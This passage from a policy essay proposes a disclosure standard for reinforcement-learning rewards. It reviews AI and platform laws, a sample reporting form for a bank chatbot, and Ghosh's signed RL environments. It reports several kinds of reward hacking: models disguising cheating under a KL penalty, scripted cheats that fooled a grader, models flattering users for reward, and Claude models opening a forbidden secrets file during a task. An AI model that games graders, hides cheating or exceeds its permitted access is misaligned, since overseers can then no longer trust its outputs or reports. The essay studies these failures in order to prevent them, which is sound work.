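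Signatories have to publish at most a summary of the model report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Neither document requires samples of what the graders received, so neither would have revealed the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI that exposed models' reasoning to the graders.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model assisting with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

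Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. It covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require a reward function, a list of graders or the instructions given to raters, so a developer could comply fully without revealing anything about what it rewarded.

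The law is more likely to reveal the effects of a bad objective than the objective itself. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Flattery and references to goblins would fall far below that threshold.

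SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that unknowingly misdescribed its graders would therefore have a plausible defence.

The law's whistleblower protection may be its most useful part for exposing flawed objectives, because employees at Meta and OpenAI knew about problems before the public did. But it mainly covers staff who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, so it probably wouldn't protect a tester who thought a chatbot "felt" slightly off.

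New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like California's law, the act concerns risk management and incidents, and it does not require developers to disclose the reward they use in training.

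### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, but the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

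Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, with a deadline for board reviews in January. The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might be expected to apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

The accord's main commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, not what they disclose about training. An auditor could still be well placed to evaluate a reward, since a company can show a contractor confidential graders and training data that it would never publish. Whether this happens will depend on the January standards and on each auditor's contract. Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's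 firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may conduct audits.

### Recommender systems

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, a common kind of optimising system that chooses which posts or videos people see. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since 17 February 2024.

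The rule does not require a formula or numerical weights, and a platform can easily comply without revealing its system's objective. For example, it might list "how long you watch similar videos" among its criteria. Users would then know that the system uses viewing time as an input, but not whether its objective is to maximise viewing time. They would need to know this to predict that the system will favour videos people find hard to stop watching.

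In 2023, Twitter voluntarily published much of its recommendation code, including the weights it gave to different reactions. The system predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by its weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and a more provocative one has a 5% chance of each. Counting only these two reactions, the first scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.285 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.70. If Twitter had disclosed only that likes and replies both matter, the statement would have been true, but readers could not have used it to predict that the provocative post would score more than twice as high.

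Regulators have needed more information than the published explanations provide. In October 2024, the Commission asked YouTube and Snapchat for detailed information about the parameters their algorithms used. In January 2025, it told X (formerly Twitter) to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, even though X had published code less than two years before. These requests suggest that a specialist reader could not learn enough from the public explanations, but they do not prove that the explanations broke the rule, because the Commission was investigating wider risks, including risks to elections and children.

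The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results, and they can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act. None of the AI laws requires both public disclosure of an optimising system and an outside audit in this way.

| Rule | Does it cover the objective? | Reader | Timing | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, in general terms | National authorities, and notified bodies for some systems | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Possible inspection, and fines |
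| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, in general terms | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025, or by August 2027 for older models | Possible evaluation by the Commission, and fines since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, model report | Intended behaviour, with training only in outline | AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Around release | Questions from the AI Office |
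| SB 53 | No | The public, and state officials for incidents | By release, since January 2026 | Penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | No | The public and state officials | From January 2027 | State oversight and penalties |
| White House accord | Not specifically | Outside auditors and company boards | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The auditors, whom the companies hire |
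| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main criteria, without weights | Anyone | Since 2023 or February 2024 | Yearly audits of the largest platforms, and fines |

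## What a disclosure standard for RL and RLHF should require

The AI Act requires developers to state what a model "is designed to optimise for" but lets them decide how much detail to give. A disclosure standard could specify the detail required, much as CONSORT replaced "improvement in depression" with a named scale and a date. Medicine is a good guide to some parts of such a standard but misleading for others.

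### Where the medical analogy holds and where it fails

The primary outcome of a clinical trial and the reward function of an RL system both define success. Descriptions of both often omit necessary details, and researchers can try many versions of either and publish only the one that worked.

Changing a reward has different consequences from changing a clinical trial's outcome. An outcome only measures what a treatment did. If researchers report depression at two weeks instead of eight, they change the reader's impression but not the patients' health. A reward produces the behaviour, so engineers who change it and retrain get a different system. In this respect a reward is more like the drug than the outcome, and the closest equivalent of the outcome is the true performance measure.

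Developers often change a reward to fix a problem. When OpenAI learned that its "Nerdy" reward favoured goblins, it removed the reward. A rule against changing rewards would have prohibited that fix. Developers should be free to change a reward as often as they like, provided they record each change. Changing the performance measure after seeing the results deserves more suspicion, because it is much closer to outcome switching.

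Medical researchers also accept disclosed changes. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* counted an explanation for a switched primary outcome as valid as long as the trial's report pointed out the change. A dated log helps outsiders too. When Goldacre and colleagues on the COMPare team could find only a protocol written after a trial had begun, they used its change log to work out the original outcomes.

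### The items

Reward Reports are the closest earlier proposal. The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) asked designers to write part of the report before deployment and to list the reward metrics they had considered and rejected. A stricter standard would require exact settings where a Reward Report has open questions. Large developers could report all twelve items in the table, and most academic teams could report nearly as many.

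| Item | What to report | Case that supports it | Academic paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| True performance measure | What the designers want, how they measure it and when they chose the measure | CIRL's driving reward was complete but favoured crashing | Yes |
| Reward components | Each formula, weight and range, and the exact input it receives | CARLA's tiny damage weight; graders that received reasoning | Yes |
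| Discounting and limits | Both discount factors, the time step, termination events and length limits | A new discount factor reshuffled the ranking of 5,196 rewards | Yes |
| Learned rewards | Rater instructions, who the raters were, their agreement, accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the base model | Meta's standards for chatbots | If it uses one |
| AI graders | Model, version and full prompt | Small differences between prompts can change OpenAI's graders' verdicts | If it uses one |
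| KL penalty | Strength, reference model, and whether it covers the reasoning | Olmo 32B disguised its cheating more often with the penalty | If it uses one |
| Environment mix | Share of training from each environment, and what varies within it | Mathematics questions whose answer was always A | Yes |
| Change log | Date, change and reason | The "Nerdy" reward | Number of rewards tried, and why the team chose the last |
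| Known reward hacks | Description, rate, and how the team looked for them | Models that cheated on programming tests | Yes |
| Preference-order test | Total reward for pairs of behaviours that people rank the same way | Crashing against staying parked | Yes |
| Paired-output test | Scores for answers to the same task with and without a feature | Goblins | Rarely |
| Input-perturbation test | Change in reward when only the forbidden input changes | Graders that received reasoning | Rarely |

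The last two tests are mainly for large developers, because they require many graded answers and are most useful when dozens of teams build graders separately. A student who trains a simulated robot with a ten-line reward function can read the code instead.

Learned rewards need the most explanation, because "human preferences" can mean very different things. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares three projects from 2022. The InstructGPT team filtered raters by how well they agreed, while Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. DeepMind asked raters about violations of particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. A reader who knows only that a model learned from human preferences cannot tell which of these judgements the reward imitates. Publishing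 the instructions also matters because unclear ones can bias the feedback systematically, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The form should name the language model that the reward model is built on, because raters are not the only source of bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their base models, so two companies could buy the same comparisons and end up with different rewards.

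Agreement between raters helps readers interpret a reward model's accuracy. Suppose two raters agree 72% of the time and all comparisons are equally hard. Each rater then gives the majority answer about 83% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72. A model that always predicted the majority answer would match only about 83% of individual labels, so an accuracy of 76% should be compared with 83% rather than 100%.

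High accuracy on a test set does not guarantee that a learned reward is safe to optimise. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that a test set can only establish that the reward is accurate on similar data. Optimising the reward changes what the policy does, and the reward may be wrong about the new behaviour.

A rate of reward hacking means little without the name of the model. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a benchmark in which rates ranged from 0 to 13.9% across 13 models. The number of attempts also matters, because a developer who finds no hacks in 1,000 random answers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

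The preference-order test has limits too. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour, and suggests automating the check with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Hand calculation did expose the rewards that favoured crashing, but only because Knox and colleagues thought to compare a crash with a parked car. The form should therefore list the pairs the developer tested, so that readers can think of others.

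### A completed form

Suppose a bank trains a chatbot to answer customers' questions about money and fills in the form before the main training run.

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| True performance measure | Share of answers that two independent advisers both judge correct and suitable, from 500 random questions a month |
| Reward | 0.5 × quality (0 to 10) + 4 × predicted chance of a thumbs-up (0 to 1) + 1 × fact check (0 or 1) |
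| Input to each grader | The question and the final answer, without the reasoning |
| Discounting and limits | No discounting; one answer per episode; answers that reach 800 tokens score 0 |
| Quality model | 30,000 comparisons by 40 financial advisers, who agree 72% of the time; 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons; instructions and base model attached |
| Thumbs-up model | 2 million ratings by customers, who received no instructions; base model attached |
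| Fact checker | Language model with reference documents; version and prompt attached |
| KL penalty | β = 0.5, on the reasoning and the answer; the reference is the model before RL |
| Environment mix | 60% budgeting, 25% borrowing, 15% investment |
| Change log | First version |
| Known reward hacks | None in 1,000 answers from a short trial run |
| Preference-order test | Correct answers beat incorrect ones in 58 of 60 pairs |
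| Paired-output test | No effect of length or politeness |
| Input-perturbation test | Replacing the reasoning in 2,000 episodes did not change any score |

The formula may reward flattery, because raising the predicted chance of a thumbs-up from 0 to 1 adds 4 points, the same as raising quality by 8 points out of 10. The bank's tests did not cover flattery. An auditor could test for it by scoring three answers to a customer who wants to put all their emergency savings into one company's shares.

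| Answer | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Fact check | Reward with weight 4 | Reward with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank warning | 8 | 0.35 | 1 | 6.40 | 5.35 |
| Enthusiastic approval | 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
| Refusal to discuss it | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.55 |

Approval passes the fact check because it expresses an opinion and states nothing false. Under the original reward, it scores 1.2 points higher than the warning. Suppose the model before RL gave the warning 90% of the time and approval 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of approval by $e^{1.2/0.5} \approx 11$, so the chatbot would approve about 55% of the time. If the bank cut the weight to 1, this would fall to about 4%. The bank would then record in the change log when it cut the weight and that it did so because flattering replies had scored higher than frank ones.

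The quality model has another flaw that nobody could find from the form. The advisers who compared answers tended to prefer definite figures. The model therefore scores "You will get £1,200 back" a point higher than "You will probably get between £800 and £1,200", even if the customer has not provided enough information for a definite answer. The 76% accuracy does not reveal this bias, because the held-out comparisons come from the same advisers. The fact checker does not catch it either, because nothing in its documents contradicts £1,200. To catch the flaw before release, somebody would have to think of comparing a definite answer with a cautious one. The monthly sample might expose it later, unless the advisers who judge the sample have the same preference.

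### Measuring how much a reward changed

A long change log would be easier to use if each entry showed how much the change mattered. The numerical difference between the old and new rewards is a misleading measure of this. Doubling every reward can make that difference large without changing the ranking of policies. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs reverses the ranking even though the numbers barely change.

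STARC, a family of distance measures, solves this problem in three steps. The first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping rewards that always cancel out. The second divides each reward by its overall size, and the third measures the distance between the results. One version is

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

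where $c(R)$ is the reward after the first step and the double bars denote size. As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, a distance near 0 means that the two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and a distance near 1 means almost the opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

For a single question with three possible answers, the first step can be to subtract the average reward. This turns the bank's original rewards of 6.40, 7.60 and 1.70 into 1.17, 2.37 and −3.53, and dividing these by their Euclidean norm gives 0.26, 0.54 and −0.80. The same two steps turn the revised rewards into 0.48, 0.33 and −0.81. Half the Euclidean distance between the two sets of numbers is about 0.15.

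That distance suggests a small change, even though the revision reversed the order of the two best answers. The measure is working as intended, because the refusal still scores far below both of them under either reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much a policy can lose under one reward when training optimises the other. Here, choosing approval loses 0.45 points under the revised reward, or 12% of the gap between the best and worst answers. A bank's customers might care a great deal about that loss, so a change log should report the distance alongside preference-order tests, not in place of them.

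Earlier measures have weaknesses that would matter in practice. EPIC, the first, scores every combination of starting and ending states, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such a move and may give it any score, which distorts the comparison. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to moves that can happen. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to compare rewards on answers it might plausibly write.

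The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes EPIC as limiting how much the policies that two rewards produce can differ in performance. Skalse and colleagues object that this guarantee covers only optimal policies, whereas theirs covers any pair of policies. In their experiments, STARC also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC or DARD did. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so a developer would have to estimate the distance from a sample.

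### Signed RL environments

A form describes what a grader should receive, but an auditor also needs to know what it did receive. Ghosh's signed environments provide a record of this for agents that run commands on a computer:

1. The agent can act only through channels that record its commands and network requests.
2. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, signs each record as it happens. Any later edit makes verification fail.
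3. A sensor reports when anything opens a forbidden file, however the agent words its command.
4. After the episode, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record and the final state of the system. Anyone with the record can repeat the calculation.

In one task, the agent had to replace a leaked credential without opening a file that held other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually while searching the whole folder for leftover copies of the old credential. Some filtered the file out of the search results, but only after they had opened it. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed these violations. When Ghosh added a paragraph that restated the rule and explained that such a search would break it, the models did not open the file in any of 24 episodes.

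Before release, each grader must also pass a test in which honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. Ghosh published 40 cheats, such as faking a test run. One of them, writing the new secret backwards in a file, initially earned full marks. Ghosh fixed the grader and kept the cheat as a permanent test. Every such fix counts as a new version of the task and gets a changelog entry. Other developers could report their results on a similar set of cheats under "known reward hacks".

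Signed records would let an auditor recompute rewards without relying on the developer's description of the grader. They are less useful for a reward model that judges conversation, because a correctly signed score can still reward flattery. Ghosh tested the graders on ordinary episodes but not on a model trained against them, and acknowledges that such a model might find new flaws. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, sells licences for further tasks, so it would benefit if the method became standard.

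### Whether non-experts can read a reward function

Public disclosure is more useful if people outside the field can understand it. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with 15 people recruited online. Participants saw the points a robot or self-driving car would earn for each action in each situation, and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. Other questions instead listed facts the robot had to make true, such as having put down a suitcase.

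Participants answered correctly 91% of the time with rewards and 93% with goals, a difference of one answer out of 45. Guessing would have produced about 33%. Participants took about the same time with each and reported similar mental effort, although 80% considered rewards more challenging.

Another 15 people tried to write rewards and goals that would produce the behaviour in a video. 47% of their rewards worked, but only 18% of their goals did. The goals failed mostly because they included temporary steps, such as holding the suitcase. When Rani and colleagues made the videos clearer for five new participants, the figures rose to 67% for rewards and 73% for goals.

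The results are encouraging for simple rewards, but the tasks had only six or seven facts, four or five actions and no element of chance. Participants could also see the right answer. Someone reading a published reward has to imagine the unwanted behaviour, such as a car crashing halfway to its destination, without being shown it. In the food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues, which did involve chance, most participants made a basic error despite having experience with RL. A published form should therefore include the totals from the preference-order tests. Readers could then see, without doing any arithmetic, that "approve the risky investment" scores 7.6 and "warn the customer" scores 6.4.

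### Who should see what

Academic teams can usually publish everything, including code. For companies, three levels of access would be more realistic.

| Material | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| True performance measure | Definition and results | Individual judgements | Same as the auditor |
| Reward components | Purpose, range and approximate weight | Exact formulas, weights and grader prompts | Same, plus all earlier versions |
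| Discounting, limits and KL penalty | Full settings | Full settings | Full settings |
| Raters | Instructions, type of rater, agreement and accuracy | Sample of comparisons | All comparisons on request |
| Grader inputs | Statement of what each grader receives | Random samples from the run | Logs on request |
| Environment mix | Broad categories | Exact shares and examples | Full list on request |
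| Change log | Major changes, with dates and reasons | Complete log | Complete log |
| Reward hacks and tests | Rates, results and pairs tested | Freedom to score other answers | Power to order further tests |
| Size of the training run | No | Yes | Yes |

Approximate weights would have let a member of the public suspect the bank's reward, but only someone with access to the graders could have confirmed the suspicion. Auditors need to know the size of the run because it was the most important missing fact in Redwood's review of OpenAI's grading errors. They should also pick the samples themselves, since a developer could choose unrepresentative ones.

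Anthropic planned a similar division for its risk report on Mythos Preview, in which some external reviewers would see the passages it had removed from the public version. Under a disclosure standard, the company would no longer choose what to withhold.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) argues for going further and releasing reward models openly, or at least partly, so that researchers can develop better ways to evaluate them. Anyone could then test an unusual comparison, such as creature words. A company could start with reward models it no longer uses.

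### Objections

Companies will object that exact weights, grader prompts and environments are trade secrets. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that developers could disclose sensitive details privately to auditors. Private disclosure answers most of the objection, but far fewer people would look for flaws. Items that reveal little to a competitor, such as whether the KL penalty covers the reasoning, should therefore be public. Contracts with data suppliers that restrict disclosure need a different solution. A standard that applied to every large developer would give all of them a reason to negotiate contracts that allow disclosure.

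Publishing a grader's details could make it easier for models to exploit, because descriptions of it might end up in their training data. The auditing game provides some evidence for this concern, since its model learned about the supposed biases of reward models from documents. OpenAI has described a test for such effects in which researchers train a model on synthetic documents about what a grader rewards, then give it tasks where this conflicts with what the user or the company's leaders want. If the model does what the grader rewards, it is probably seeking reward and not just trying to be helpful.

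Keeping prompts and test answers at the auditor level would reduce this risk. Ghosh also puts a unique string in each copy of a task so that developers can find the task and remove it from training data, though this would not catch a paraphrase. Secrecy offers limited protection because a model can discover a grader's weaknesses by trial and error during training. For example, the model learned the "Nerdy" reward's preference for goblins even though OpenAI did not know about it.

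Some items take longer to report than others. Most settings are already in a configuration file, so copying them into a form should take an hour or two. Redwood Research estimated that a large developer would need a few hours of work to notice that graders were receiving the model's reasoning, and that one person would need about two weeks to set up a fairly reliable check. This is little work compared with training a frontier model, although documenting hundreds of environments would take much longer. A small academic team should not have to do the same work, so the standard requires less of papers.

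Box-ticking is the hardest problem, because it has affected both medical and machine learning checklists. Asking for numbers and files would help. An author can easily tick "yes, we describe our reward", but has to calculate the total reward for a crash in order to report it. A program could also compare the form with the training settings and report any differences. Someone would still have to be assigned to read the answers.

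Legal risk could make companies deliberately vague. Gilbert and colleagues hoped that Reward Reports would help people sue over harm, because a documented risk is one that the designers could have foreseen. A company's lawyers might therefore advise engineers not to write down their doubts. Requiring exact settings leaves less room for vagueness than asking open-ended questions, but companies could still be vague about the reasons they give in a change log. A regulator could partly offset this by treating companies that promptly and honestly record a mistake more leniently than companies that leave it out.

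Keeping a dated log is at least practical. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and two days later Anthropic added a changelog that listed even spelling changes. That changelog covers corrections to the document, whereas for a log of changes to the reward, the teams that train the model would have to record their changes as they make them.

### A trial with planted flaws

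A randomised experiment could measure how much a full specification helps reviewers. Researchers would write short papers about invented RL systems, plant one flaw in each specification, and prepare a sound version of each paper for comparison. The flaws should vary in how hard they are to find. One reward might favour crashing, another might fail only at the stated discount factor, and a third paper might include a sample of grader inputs that contains reasoning.

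The researchers would then assign reviewers at random to four groups:

- an ordinary paper, with no special instructions
- an ordinary paper, with a duty to check the objective
- a paper with the full specification, with no special instructions
- a paper with the full specification, with a duty to check the objective

The duty would require reviewers to name two behaviours where people clearly prefer one to the other, estimate the total reward for each, and state whether the preferred behaviour earns more or what information they would need to tell. All reviewers would agree to take part in a study of peer review but would learn about the planted flaws only afterwards. Each would review only one paper, so that finding a flaw did not prompt them to look for one in the next.

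The main outcome would be the share of reviewers who identified the planted flaw. Two assessors, unaware of each reviewer's group, would compare the reviews with a description of the flaw written beforehand. The researchers would also record how often reviewers reported a serious flaw in a sound paper and how long each review took, since a small improvement might not justify a long check. If 20% of reviewers found the flaw in an hour without the duty and 50% found it in an hour and a half with it, the duty would raise the number of flaws found per hour of reviewing from 0.2 to 0.33.

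To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant increase from 20% to 50% between two groups, a trial would need about 39 reviewers of flawed papers in each group. For an increase from 20% to 35%, it would need about 138 in each, or 552 across the four groups, plus a smaller number to review the sound papers. The larger trial would be safer, since PRE-REPORT was too small to rule out a modest effect.

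The researchers could give the same papers and instructions to language models at little extra cost. If the models found most of the flaws in the full specifications, conferences could run the check on every submission and ask human reviewers to look only at the papers that failed. The trial would not show whether companies fill in the form honestly or whether anyone would act on reported flaws.
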